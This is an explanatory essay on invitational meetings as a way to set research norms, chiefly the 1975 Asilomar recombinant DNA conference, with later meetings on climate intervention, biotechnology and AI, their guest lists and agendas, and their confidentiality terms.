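# Small invitational meetings as a way to set norms for risky technologies

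## What these meetings are and how to judge whether they worked

The organisers of an invitational meeting choose the participants and ask them to discuss, or agree on, how people should handle a technology. The best-known example is the Asilomar conference of February 1975. About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to decide whether their field should go on combining DNA from different organisms, and under what precautions. Researchers have since held similar meetings on climate engineering and, several times, on artificial intelligence.

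The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting faced a problem common to all of these cases: a small number of people had learned to make something that might be dangerous, no rule covered it, and the legislators who could have written one knew much less about the work than the people doing it. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), David Baltimore, one of the organisers, reminded the participants on the opening morning that they had no one else to turn to if they could not reach consensus. Such a meeting can establish a research norm, which is a shared expectation about what researchers in a field may or may not do, whether or not any law backs it. It can also give the false impression that a risk has been dealt with.

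### What people feared in the 1970s

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Bacteria produce enzymes that cut DNA at particular points, and in 1972 researchers in California found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, which will join to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. A biologist could then splice a piece of frog, fly or virus DNA into a small ring of bacterial DNA, put the ring into a bacterium and let the bacterium copy it as it multiplied. The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. So a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, or a gene from a tumour-causing virus, might leave the laboratory inside a microbe and spread among people with unpredictable effects.

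Laboratory habits made this worse. Peterson (2010) explained in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that many of the scientists entering the field had trained in biochemistry and knew little about handling germs. Some moved cultures by sucking them into a glass pipette, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. Still, nobody had evidence of harm. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) wrote in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked scientists everywhere to join them in a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt) on two types of experiment, and proposed an international meeting early the next year to review the situation.

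### How an invitational meeting differs from its neighbours

That 1974 text was an open letter with eleven signatories. Most people asked to sign an open letter accept or refuse a finished text, whereas someone at a meeting can argue for changing it. Because signing requires no discussion, a letter can have a very large number of signatories. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for an international framework that could slow AI development.

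*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records that the organisers invited individuals for their expertise or their involvement in the research, and did not seek official representation from any government or scientific agency. This distinguishes Asilomar from a diplomatic summit, where delegates speak for states, and from a government advisory panel, where an official appoints the members and then accepts or rejects their advice. It also differed from a standards committee, which is a standing body that follows a fixed procedure, usually to write technical specifications, and remains in place to revise them.

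In practice, these forms overlap. The US National Academy of Sciences sponsored the 1975 conference, and two federal agencies helped pay for it. The 1974 letter came out of a one-day meeting of seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. Newspapers called King Charles III's 2026 AI gathering a summit, but the partners named in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) are companies: Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI. Classification depends on who chose the participants and whether those participants could bind anyone but themselves.

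### The main cases

Organisers returned to the Asilomar site in 2010, 2017 and 2025. The 2010 conference concerned climate intervention, or deliberate attempts to alter the climate. The organisers announced it through PR Newswire in *Unprecedented International Conference Focuses on Social and Ecological Ramifications of Climate Intervention*, and KQED's *Geoengineering Report* covered the findings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, describes itself as best known for the 2017 AI principles. The historian Cobb (2025) took part in the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 and wrote about it in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) covered the King's September 2026 meeting. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, and Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, described that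 year's meeting of The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley.

| Date | Subject and place | Convener | Participants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27 February 1975 | Recombinant DNA, Asilomar | Committee chaired by Paul Berg, for the National Academy of Sciences | 155, including 21 from the news media | Summary statement with safety rules |
| 22–26 March 2010 | Climate intervention, Asilomar | Climate Response Fund, with Guttman Initiatives | More than 150 | Report calling for more research |
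| January 2015 | AI, Puerto Rico | Future of Life Institute | Several dozen | Open letter on research priorities |
| January 2017 | AI, Asilomar | Future of Life Institute | More than 100 | 23 principles |
| February 2025 | Biotechnology, Asilomar | Luis Campos (Rice), Drew Endy (Stanford), Science History Institute | About 300 | 27 "entreaties" |
| September 2026 | AI, United Kingdom | King Charles III | AI leaders | Ten Dumfries House Principles, published in December |
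| October 2026 | AI, Berkeley (The Curve) | Golden Gate Institute for AI | A few hundred | Debate, including on limits to how capable models should become |

### Tests for a durable norm

A list of products says little about whether anything changed in laboratories. A research norm is durable if it meets four conditions.

Someone must be able to break a norm, and other people must be able to tell when that happens. The 1975 text easily meets this test. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) told researchers to put off any experiment with more than ten litres of culture if the recombinant DNA could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. It also ruled out pipetting by mouth in all but the safest class of work. A visitor to the laboratory could check both. The drafters of the 2025 texts called them entreaties,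 and the organisers published any that won the support of a tenth of the attendees. Making Science Public's blog post *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) draws on the philosophy of language to describe the change: in 1975 the speakers committed themselves to a course of action, while in 2025 they asked somebody else to act. On this view, a regulator can turn a commitment into a rule but cannot do the same with a request.

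The distinction is useful, but the conclusion goes a little too far. Requests do sometimes produce rules. The signatories of the 1974 letter asked the NIH for an advisory committee, and the NIH had one by the time the Asilomar statement appeared. But signers cannot break a request they make to someone else, so a request alone does not create a norm among them.

A meeting has set a norm only if people who would rather not follow it do so anyway. Their compliance is much better evidence than a show of hands, and restraint among those who already wanted to hold back proves very little. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). Many other scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports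 that researchers universally observed the moratorium.

The norm must also last after the people who wrote it go back to their own work. It can loosen without failing this test. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that protection should be strictest at the start and change as the assessment of the risks changed, and Grace found that by 2015 the resulting guidelines placed few constraints on the research. Berg and colleagues meant the rules to be relaxed if the evidence supported it. But a rule that lapses because nobody is responsible for it has not lasted, even if no one repealed it.

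Finally, the norm must have changed what people did. If the participants only wrote down what everyone was about to do anyway, the meeting may have been harmless or even helpful, but it deserves no credit for the result.

### Tests for legitimised inaction

Legitimised inaction occurs when a meeting makes a risk appear under control and, as a result, nobody takes a measure that would have reduced it. Critics make this charge often and rather loosely. Establishing it requires three things together.

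A stronger measure counts only if someone able to adopt it was considering it. Fredrickson describes bills that meet this test, which legislators drafted in Congress, states and townships after the 1975 conference. An essay such as the bioethicist Leon Kass's 1971 call in *Science* for political control of research, which *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* covers, shows only that people were discussing the idea.

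Someone must then have used the meeting as a reason against that measure. It isn't enough that the scientists hoped for this. Berg later wrote, as quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This is good evidence of motive, but it does not show that any legislator dropped a bill because of Asilomar.

A meeting that headed off a law counts as a failure only if the risk also stayed unaddressed. Without this condition, a meeting that prevented a clumsy law by dealing with the hazard itself would count as a failure. The fair standard is what people could have known at the time, because judging by outcomes would treat a careless meeting the same as a careful one whenever the hazard turned out to be imaginary. A single meeting can also both succeed and fail, if it sets a lasting norm for one risk and serves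 as an excuse for neglecting another.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to establish

Documents contain evidence about most of these conditions, but not about what would have happened without the meeting. Katja Grace ran into this difficulty in her case study of Asilomar for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. She wanted to find out what the conference could teach people preparing for those risks.

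Grace split the question of success into parts and reached different answers. The predicted dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, though people still dispute whether scientists in 1975 should have known that. The actions mostly achieved their immediate aims: researchers kept to the moratorium, the NIH adopted the recommendations, and biologists bred weakened host bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory. She cautions that this success is not very surprising, because she chose these actions in hindsight for having proved important. The same caution applies to much writing on the subject.

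She then asked whether the precautions would have worked had the danger been real, and considered two scenarios. In one, everything looks to the scientists as it did in 1975, but the research is about as dangerous as anyone thought plausible. The precautions would have helped somewhat, though the weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their makers believed. The value of that help depends on the hazard. Suppose a harmful organism escapes about once a month and the precautions halve that rate. That would halve the problem if the organism causes a short stomach ache, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by a month.

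In the other scenario, the danger is great and the scientists recognize this on closer study. They had already drawn up a graded scale with a class of deferred experiments at the top, so they could have moved many experiments to stricter containment (the physical and biological barriers that keep an organism from escaping or surviving outside). Stopping most of the field would have meant giving up far more. Grace points to the participants' wish to avoid outside regulation and continue their work, and to some participants' belief that nobody should constrain science at all. She leaves open whether a shared sense of moderate danger would have overcome these motives.

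Both scenarios imagine a different danger but the same meeting. Deciding whether a meeting deserves credit for a norm means asking what would have happened without it, given the same danger. By that test, Asilomar deserves less credit than its reputation suggests. Berg had put off his own most worrying experiment in 1971, after a colleague telephoned to object. A British working party had reported to Parliament in January 1975, the month before the conference, and Berg and colleagues acknowledged in their statement that national bodies in many countries were already drafting codes of practice. Some containment rules would probably have been adopted without the conference. It may well have brought them sooner and made them more alike across countries, and it gave working scientists a larger part in writing them. Grace also counts better general laboratory safety as a real gain and attention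 drawn away from natural bioweapons as a probable loss.

Selection is a further problem, because the conditions that make a meeting possible also make restraint likely. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale, in a report by Michigan Public (2025), recalled that "a very tiny number of people" did this work in the 1970s, which made it possible to keep things more or less under control. In a field that small, colleagues might have restrained one another without a conference. Grace treats Asilomar as one data point. Without a proper comparison, the most useful evidence is that someone dropped a planned experiment and said why, or that a funder changed its terms and cited the meeting's text.

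### A disputed memory

Later organisers have relied on Asilomar as proof that the method works, so the quality of that proof matters. In *Taking responsibility*, the historian of science Hurlbut (2025) calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" precedent. He sees its legacy much more in the approach it made standard than in its specific rules. That approach is self-regulation, in which scientists make, and usually police, the rules for their own conduct. As scientists tell the story, they took responsibility, earned the public's trust and secured the benefits of the technology for everyone. Hurlbut grants that self-regulation can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run, but argues that in the long run it has bred "reactive distrust".

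He had made a related argument earlier in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on the gene-editing technique CRISPR that he wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argued that scientists who regulate themselves also shape which forms of governance a society gets to consider, beginning with how narrowly they frame the question. If that is right, the 1975 conference could pass every test for a durable norm and still have done damage that those tests don't measure.

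According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Campos opened the 2025 anniversary meeting by setting out three competing accounts of Asilomar: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption that harmed science, and an elitist affair that shut people out. Some people who retell the story have a stake in it. The European Molecular Biology Organization reshaped the lesson of Asilomar to support its own role as an expert adviser on science policy, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

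The evidence on trust is mixed. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, lawsuits and recrimination after the conference, which fits Hurlbut's account better than the celebratory one. But Berg, an insider, believed that scientists had gained public trust by raising the alarm about their own work, and that they would have lost trust if outsiders had raised it first.

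## Who is invited and what is left off the agenda

The guest list and the agenda both limit what an invitational meeting can conclude. A question left off the agenda gets no speaker, no background paper and usually no time. A danger that nobody present knows much about may go unexamined even if it is on the agenda. The guest list and the agenda also tend to influence each other. Organisers who ask how to keep a bacterium inside a laboratory will naturally invite people who grow bacteria, and those people are likely to think of danger as something that escapes from a laboratory.

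### The guest list in 1975

According to their report on the conference, Berg and colleagues invited people whom the session chairmen had picked, people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help to assess the hazards or deal with them. They wrote that they kept the numbers down to get "the most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks". Fredrickson reports that Berg asked for suggestions but made the final selection himself. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from research, government and industrial institutions in the United States, 51 from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 from the news media, though Fredrickson's own list names only 16 journalists.

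The rule favoured people with a stake in the answer, since anyone planning recombinant DNA experiments stood to lose by a long halt. Grace found that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, had all noticed that their colleagues considered their own experiments safe and other people's less so. Robert Pollack, the microbiologist whose telephone call in 1971 led Berg to put off his experiment, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at risk. Fredrickson's list of participants does not include Pollack or Janet Mertz, the graduate student in Berg's laboratory whose description of the experiment had alarmed Pollack.

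Still, Grace notes that Berg and his colleagues seem to have picked some guests because those guests were worried. One was Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, who had answered the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions and with a pledge to stop some of his own experiments. Another was Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, who wrote a one-man minority report because he thought his working group's recommendations were too lax.

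Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut complained in Issues in Science and Technology that Americans dominated the meeting, with "a sprinkling of representatives from Europe and none from the developing world". The participant list supports the claim about the developing world better than the rest of the complaint. Excluding journalists, 38% of the participants worked outside the United States, most of them in Europe, and five came from the Soviet Union. But the list contains nobody from Africa, Latin America, or any part of Asia except Japan and Israel.

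The organisers did worst at finding experts on the hazards. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. According to Fredrickson, the members sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little such experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view".

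Some of these gaps may have made the meeting too strict. Critics later said that the participants had paid too little attention to how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become a dangerous gut pathogen. The working group's report covered the point, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it. Specialists set the worry aside only in 1977, at a conference in Falmouth. With more people like Anderson, the meeting might have produced looser rules for *E. coli*, though ecologists might have asked for stricter ones elsewhere.

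### What the organisers ruled out

The programme had five subject areas, four scientific and one on "ethical and legal concerns". For each area, a chairman and a handful of colleagues chose the speakers. Three working groups prepared reports on the hazards. Their mandate included identifying potential biohazards and gathering evidence about the risks, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The talks on "ethical and legal concerns" were mostly about legal matters, such as regulation and who would pay if somebody got hurt.

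Biological weapons were off the agenda at Asilomar from the first morning. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Baltimore's opening remarks, in which he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said the meeting was not designed to deal with the matter. He was apparently responding to the working group on plasmids, the small rings of bacterial DNA that researchers used to carry foreign genes. On the eve of the conference, the group had written that military use might be the greatest hazard. It wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microorganisms for any military purpose.

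The organisers left that passage out of the draft that participants voted on. When someone asked why, Baltimore said people at the meeting disagreed about whether this was a practical matter or a philosophical one about the right of free inquiry. Berg then offered a substitute saying that some experiments should not be done at all with the containment "available today". It passed with only a few dissenters. The substitute did not mention weapons, and it left open whether better containment might one day make the same experiments acceptable. Forty years later, Berg gave Grace a different reason for the exclusion. He said participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and it seemed better to concentrate on the immediate problem.

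Leaving out weapons probably did little harm. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, came into force a month after the conference, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran a weapons programme that used recombinant DNA. That programme had begun before Asilomar, and a statement from the biologists there would have been unlikely to stop it.

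Yet Baltimore seems to have learned only after the conference, when an official telephoned him, that the treaty already applied to new kinds of biological weapon. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, could have told him. Meselson had isolated the first restriction enzyme, the kind of enzyme that made recombinant DNA possible, and had helped persuade President Nixon to give up the American biological weapons programme. Cobb found no sign that anyone considered inviting Meselson.

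The organisers also excluded the genetic alteration of human beings. Grace, citing the historian Sheldon Krimsky, says Baltimore's reason was that the subject was so full of values and political motives that it would confuse the technical discussion. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, confirmed that they had deliberately left out ethical questions because there was too little time and it was premature to discuss applications that were "so speculative and certainly not imminent".

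They were right that human applications were some way off. In 1990 the federal advisory committee on recombinant DNA was still considering whether to extend an early experiment that put a recombinant gene into patients. But scientists had spent much of the two decades before Asilomar speculating in public about such applications. Historian Christina Brandt's *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the geneticist Hermann Muller told American audiences in the late 1950s that society would one day copy outstanding people by cloning. It names Joshua Lederberg, who was at Asilomar, as another leading contributor to these visions. Brandt writes that by the late 1970s molecular biologists were dismissing public fears as fantasy, even though those fears repeated what scientists had said earlier.

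Lack of time was only part of the explanation. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, Berg had presented his planned experiments to about eighty people, who argued until midnight about whether anyone should do such work. Many of the young Europeans had Hitler in mind, and they talked about ethics. The journalist John Lear, quoted by Cobb, wrote that Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards but could not get a word in. Berg therefore already preferred the safety question several years before he chaired the 1975 committee.

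The purposes of the research got little attention either. Fredrickson mentions that the organisers had asked speakers to play down the benefits, presumably so that the promise of new medicines would not crowd out the discussion of risk. This kept speakers from promoting the research, but it also removed the natural occasion to ask who would benefit. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), one of the organisers, a Stanford researcher, knew about a pending patent application on the technique and told nobody, because he feared that people would see the conference as an attempt to end the moratorium so that its organisers could make money. He had not helped to invent the process, but the participants were setting rules for an industry without knowing that somebody had applied to patent its basic method.

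### The letter from Science for the People

Some biologists wanted the wider questions on the agenda. On the third morning, participants received copies of *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, by Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues from the genetic engineering group of Science for the People, an organisation of politically active scientists. They wrote that the public had to take part in decisions about the research and that molecular biologists could not regulate it wisely on their own. They asked for the moratorium to continue until several proposals for widening public involvement had taken effect.

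The conference never formally discussed the letter, and scientific presentations took up the rest of the morning. Brenner later said that most people "just read and threw away" the document, which he regretted. Nobody from the group was there to defend it. Cobb attributes this to "complex reasons", and the group may have stayed away partly by choice. One member, Jonathan King, said that putting "one left guy" among some 150 participants would have been a set-up.

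King's worry is a serious one for anyone drawing up a guest list. A lone critic has almost no chance of changing the result, but the organisers can point to the critic's presence as proof that they listened. By staying away, though, the group made its case only in writing.

Members of Science for the People explained in their magazine why they did not trust the process. *Gene Implantation* complained that the moratorium and the guidelines looked like measures for the public's welfare, although nobody had informed or consulted the public. *Dealing With Experts* argued that scientists on the verge of a discovery can gain publications, appointments and eventually a way into business, so the benefits and risks they face may differ from those of most working people. The members proposed popular control of science policy, perhaps through labour unions, which would have been hard to arrange in 1975.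 But their observation about incentives agrees with what Berg, Watson and Singer said about their own colleagues.

The letter's signatories were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, so nobody could reasonably attribute their objections to ignorance of the science. One of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the team that first isolated a gene, in 1969.

### Does a narrow question shut people out?

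Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut turned complaints of this kind into a general argument. Scientists first reduce the question to the risks they understand best, which in 1975 meant the accidental escape of a dangerous organism from a laboratory. The solution then has to be technical, and the conference proposed four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Few people outside the field can say whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* will survive in a human gut, so everyone else has to defer to the scientists. If the public later asks about something different, such as who will own the seeds, scientists treat the question as a misunderstanding of the science. Society loses the chance to decide which kinds of progress it wants, even though nobody openly refused it that choice.

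Their main evidence is the dispute over genetically modified crops. The participants in 1975 did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because, the three authors say, they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. When American regulators later approved such releases with little public notice, activists had to sue to get the environmental assessments that existing law required. Wrecked research plots, consumer boycotts, import restrictions and a case at the World Trade Organization followed. The authors interpret these events as citizens around the world reopening the subjects that Asilomar had closed.

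Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because they had restricted it to scientific issues, and that this kind of meeting does not suit a subject like stem cell research, where the real disagreement is moral. The dispute over weapons supports their view. A single paragraph on the subject divided the participants on principle, and they had only until noon on the last day to finish. If they had also taken up human heredity and patents, they might well have gone home with no safety rules, leaving only a moratorium that had no one to enforce it.

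But the same episode suggests that the organisers overestimated the danger. Berg's substitute sentence was also a value judgement, since it ruled out some experiments whatever their scientific interest, and nearly everyone accepted it. Stem cells are also a less clear contrast than Berg and Baltimore suggest. The National Academies issued guidelines for that research and asked institutions doing it to set up special oversight committees. Experts wrote workable rules despite moral disagreement, although Congress had already settled part of the argument by restricting the use of public money.

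The critics have shown that the excluded subjects came back, but not that excluding them made the later conflict worse or that a conference with a broader agenda would have prevented it. Regulators approved modified crops many years after the conference, and nothing the participants said in 1975 prevented those regulators from holding a proper public discussion first. Brandt traces West Germany's especially fierce controversy over genetic engineering to debates in the 1960s about eugenics and human cloning, so Germans would probably have argued about these subjects whatever the agenda in California.

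Jasanoff and her co-authors thought the early framing had left research almost free of oversight. Berg and Singer also believed it had distorted later regulation, but in the opposite direction. They wrote that government agencies applied special criteria to anything made with the technique because scientists had talked mainly about its novelty. A plant with one precisely known genetic change faced stricter requirements than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. The two complaints are compatible, since one concerns experiments and the other products. Both suggest that an agenda can influence policy long after it is set.

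A narrow agenda seems defensible when the organisers have to decide something quickly and say openly what they are leaving for others. It also matters a good deal whether anyone else can take up the remaining topics. Governments already had a treaty on biological weapons, but there was no comparable forum for the release of modified crops, and policymakers could easily treat safety as the only question.

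Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut would like a process that revisits its starting assumptions. They cite a 1996 proposal by the US National Research Council for experts and the public to repeatedly reconsider which risks they had chosen to study. That is hard in three and a half days, but a convener could commit to a later meeting with a different programme committee.

### Discussion among people who already agree

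Inviting similar people may affect how they reason as well as what they know. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005 and published the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited about sixty people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, and divided them into ten groups of about six, each drawn from a single city. The groups discussed three questions: whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. They spent about fifteen minutes on each question and tried to reach a group decision. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

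On all three questions, the Boulder residents became more liberal on average and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative. Opinions within the groups grew more alike, and the gap between the two cities widened. The final answers were private, so people had apparently changed their minds and were not just going along with the group. The usual explanation is that members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and grow more confident when others agree with them.

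There are good reasons to be careful about applying this to scientists. The Colorado groups were very small, had only a few minutes, and discussed political questions on which nobody could produce an experimental result. The participants at Asilomar met for more than three days and looked at data. They also distrusted one another. Fredrickson describes virologists, plasmid specialists and others who each feared that strangers would restrict their line of work. Opinion on the details of containment sometimes moved towards caution. The working group on animal viruses first proposed that most experiments could proceed under existing guidelines for moderately risky tumour viruses. A day later, it also endorsed biological containment for experiments that put viral DNA into bacteria.

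The finding applies better to the views participants already shared when they arrived. Almost everyone at Asilomar thought the research should go on in some form, and on the last morning an overwhelming majority voted by show of hands to resume it with safeguards. Nobody recorded opinions privately beforehand, so there is no way to measure whether three days together had strengthened that belief. People from outside the field were most likely to challenge that belief in particular, but the organisers had invited very few of them. Even a few outsiders can make a difference. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak, described what the courts might do to a scientist whose experiment injured someone, and by most accounts he frightened his listeners into taking the next day's rules more seriously.

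### Climate intervention, 2010

The organisers of the 2010 conference on climate intervention chose the Asilomar site to remind people of the 1975 meeting there. The convener was the Climate Response Fund, a new nonprofit led by Margaret Leinen, an oceanographer who had been a senior official at the National Science Foundation. A scientific committee under the climate scientist Michael MacCracken drew up the programme. The participants were more varied than Berg's and included social scientists, lawyers, ethicists and members of environmental organisations as well as natural scientists. They discussed techniques for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth and for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

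Before the conference began, critics objected to Leinen, whose fund had convened it. She had been chief science officer of Climos, a company that her son, Dan Whaley, had founded. Climos hoped to earn money by fertilising the ocean with iron, so that plankton would grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Rules that made such experiments respectable might therefore have helped a family business. The critics were objecting to an apparent conflict of interest, so they did not need to show that Leinen had acted on it. Although MacCracken's committee had charge of the content, the complaint gave anyone who disliked the result a reason to dismiss it.

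Peterson's *Asilomar Case Summary* cites a *Wired* report from the second day of the conference, headlined "Climate Hackers want to write their own rules". The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that monitors new technologies, went further and joined dozens of other groups in an open letter opposing the whole event. The groups argued that the world should first decide whether geoengineering was acceptable. The conference skipped that question and addressed the proper conditions for experiments, and a better guest list would not have put it on the agenda.

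MacCracken's committee published its report in November 2010. It recommended more research and offered five principles for it: the work should serve the collective benefit of humanity and the environment, governments should settle responsibility and liability, researchers should work openly and cooperatively, independent experts should keep reassessing the results, and the public should be involved and give consent. These principles are sensible, but outsiders would find it hard to detect a violation. A principle of collective benefit doesn't give researchers a clear point at which to stop, as a rule against growing more than ten litres of a hazardous culture does.

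Diplomats made the more consequential decision. In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined, asked governments to allow no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until they had an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small, controlled studies. The request was not binding. Neither it nor the Asilomar principles stopped a Canadian company from spreading about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off British Columbia in 2012. The company said it wanted to revive the salmon fishery.

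In 1975 the NIH paid for much of the relevant research and was ready to attach conditions to its grants. The Climate Response Fund had no such partner, and there was little outdoor experimentation for its principles to restrain. So the 2010 conference does not show that a wider guest list weakens the result, but it suggests that a varied guest list cannot make up for a convener whom critics distrust and an agenda that treats the main question as settled.

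### The anniversary meeting of 2025

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting tried to correct both the guest list and the agenda of 1975. In his essay on the event, Cobb recalls that the 1975 participants included few women and were virtually all white, and says the organisers now aimed to bring together a wide range of people. Biological weapons were now on the agenda, and Cobb took part in the debates about them. Preparatory meetings in Houston, Paris and New York had covered the legacy of Asilomar and the role of the media there.

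Of the roughly 300 participants, 50 came as "Next Generation Leaders". This addressed Brenner's old complaint that "pretty old people" did the real talking in the 1975 debate while the graduate students kept quiet. One of the 50 described her visit on GMWatch, a website critical of genetic engineering. She met people from the social sciences, art, journalism and nongovernmental organisations as well as synthetic biology, but concluded that most participants "effectively worked in biotechnology". This is one person's impression, and she may have counted as biotechnologists some people who would describe themselves differently. But it fits how guest lists usually grow, with organisers starting from their own field and then adding others.

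A coalition of civil society groups rejected the approach in an open statement. According to GMWatch, the signatories work on farming, pesticides, ecology, human genetics and science in the public interest. They called a laboratory origin for COVID-19 plausible and said that tighter controls on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities, might have prevented the pandemic. Tina Stevens and Stuart Newman of the Alliance for Humane Biotechnology, one of the signatories, blamed the 1975 conference for setting the precedent that scientists "would oversee their own enterprises". Critics also questioned the meeting's funding. The organisers declared that their funders had no direct influence on its design or aims. In response, another GMWatch article cited Krimsky's observation that scientists typically do not feel susceptible to the influences known to affect public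 officials.

Inviting more people could not have met the objection about self-regulation. People who think scientists should not write the rules for their own work will also object to a meeting that scientists convene, however many artists and campaigners attend. They might be satisfied if they helped choose the questions, or if a body that answers to voters made the decision. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut had asked for inclusion when the agenda is set, before most guests are invited.

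The wider guest list may also have made it harder to agree on anything specific, since the group was more varied and had many more subjects to cover. The participants in 2025 produced 27 entreaties, while those in 1975 produced a set of laboratory rules. The comparison is not a fair test of the guest list, though, because in 1975 a moratorium was in force and researchers were waiting to hear what they could do next, whereas in 2025 nobody's experiments depended on the outcome.

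## What confidentiality gains and costs

Organisers must decide how much outsiders may learn about the discussion, and how soon. Confidentiality terms vary a great deal, though critics tend to call any closed meeting secret.

### Four degrees of closure

The mildest restriction is to make the meeting invitation-only but let everyone inside report what they like. The 2010 climate conference seems to have worked this way, since *Wired* was reporting on it by the second day. Under delayed reporting, journalists may quote speakers by name but must wait until an agreed time. Under unattributed reporting, usually in the form of the Chatham House Rule, participants may immediately repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Under full secrecy, nobody may describe the discussion, and sometimes the meeting itself is kept secret.

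| Meeting | Closest degree of closure | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, July 1957 | Full secrecy for the sessions | Press kept out; joint statement at the end |
| Asilomar, February 1975 | Delayed reporting | Press present; no copy filed until the end |
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | Between unattributed reporting and full secrecy | No media; nothing shared without the speaker's permission |
| Harvard, May 2016 | Full secrecy until publication of a paper | No contact with journalists, no posts on Twitter |
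| Asilomar, January 2017 | Delayed reporting, with a veto for each speaker | Videos and slides posted if the speaker approved |
| The Curve, October 2026 | Unattributed reporting for much of the programme | Press present; many speakers unnamed |

The 1975 terms were fairly loose. The invited journalists had to hold their stories for less than four days. According to Fredrickson, they could use their own tape recorders for writing but not for broadcasting. The organisers also made an official recording, which any speaker could ask them to stop. Nobody did, but asking in front of reporters would only have drawn attention to the remark. In their report on the conference, Berg and colleagues proposed that the National Academy of Sciences keep the seven reels and forbid copying, because they had promised participants that the tapes were only for the archive. The organisers published no proceedings.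 Those who ran an earlier Asilomar meeting, on tumour viruses in January 1973, invited no press but did publish the proceedings.

The organisers of the Puerto Rico meeting announced "Chatham House Rules". According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), they took this to mean that nobody would share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. That is stricter than the actual Rule, which lets participants freely repeat what was said. The terms were looser about identity, which the Rule protects for everyone present, because the institute published a list of participants and a captioned group photograph. It also posted the programme and the slides from 13 of the 17 listed talks. Outsiders can therefore find out who spoke on which subject, but they can learn very little about what was said in the panel discussions.

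Two years later the institute called its terms a "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, explained that the organisers would post videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, and that they expected to post almost everything. Speakers who can veto publication have less reason to be guarded when they talk. But the veto also lets them hide awkward exchanges, and they have the most reason to do so.

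### What people say when nobody can quote them

At The Curve in October 2026, Newton heard several speakers suggest that the world may want to limit how intelligent future AI systems can become. A strict limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The sessions were under the Chatham House Rule, so Newton could report the idea but not name the speakers.

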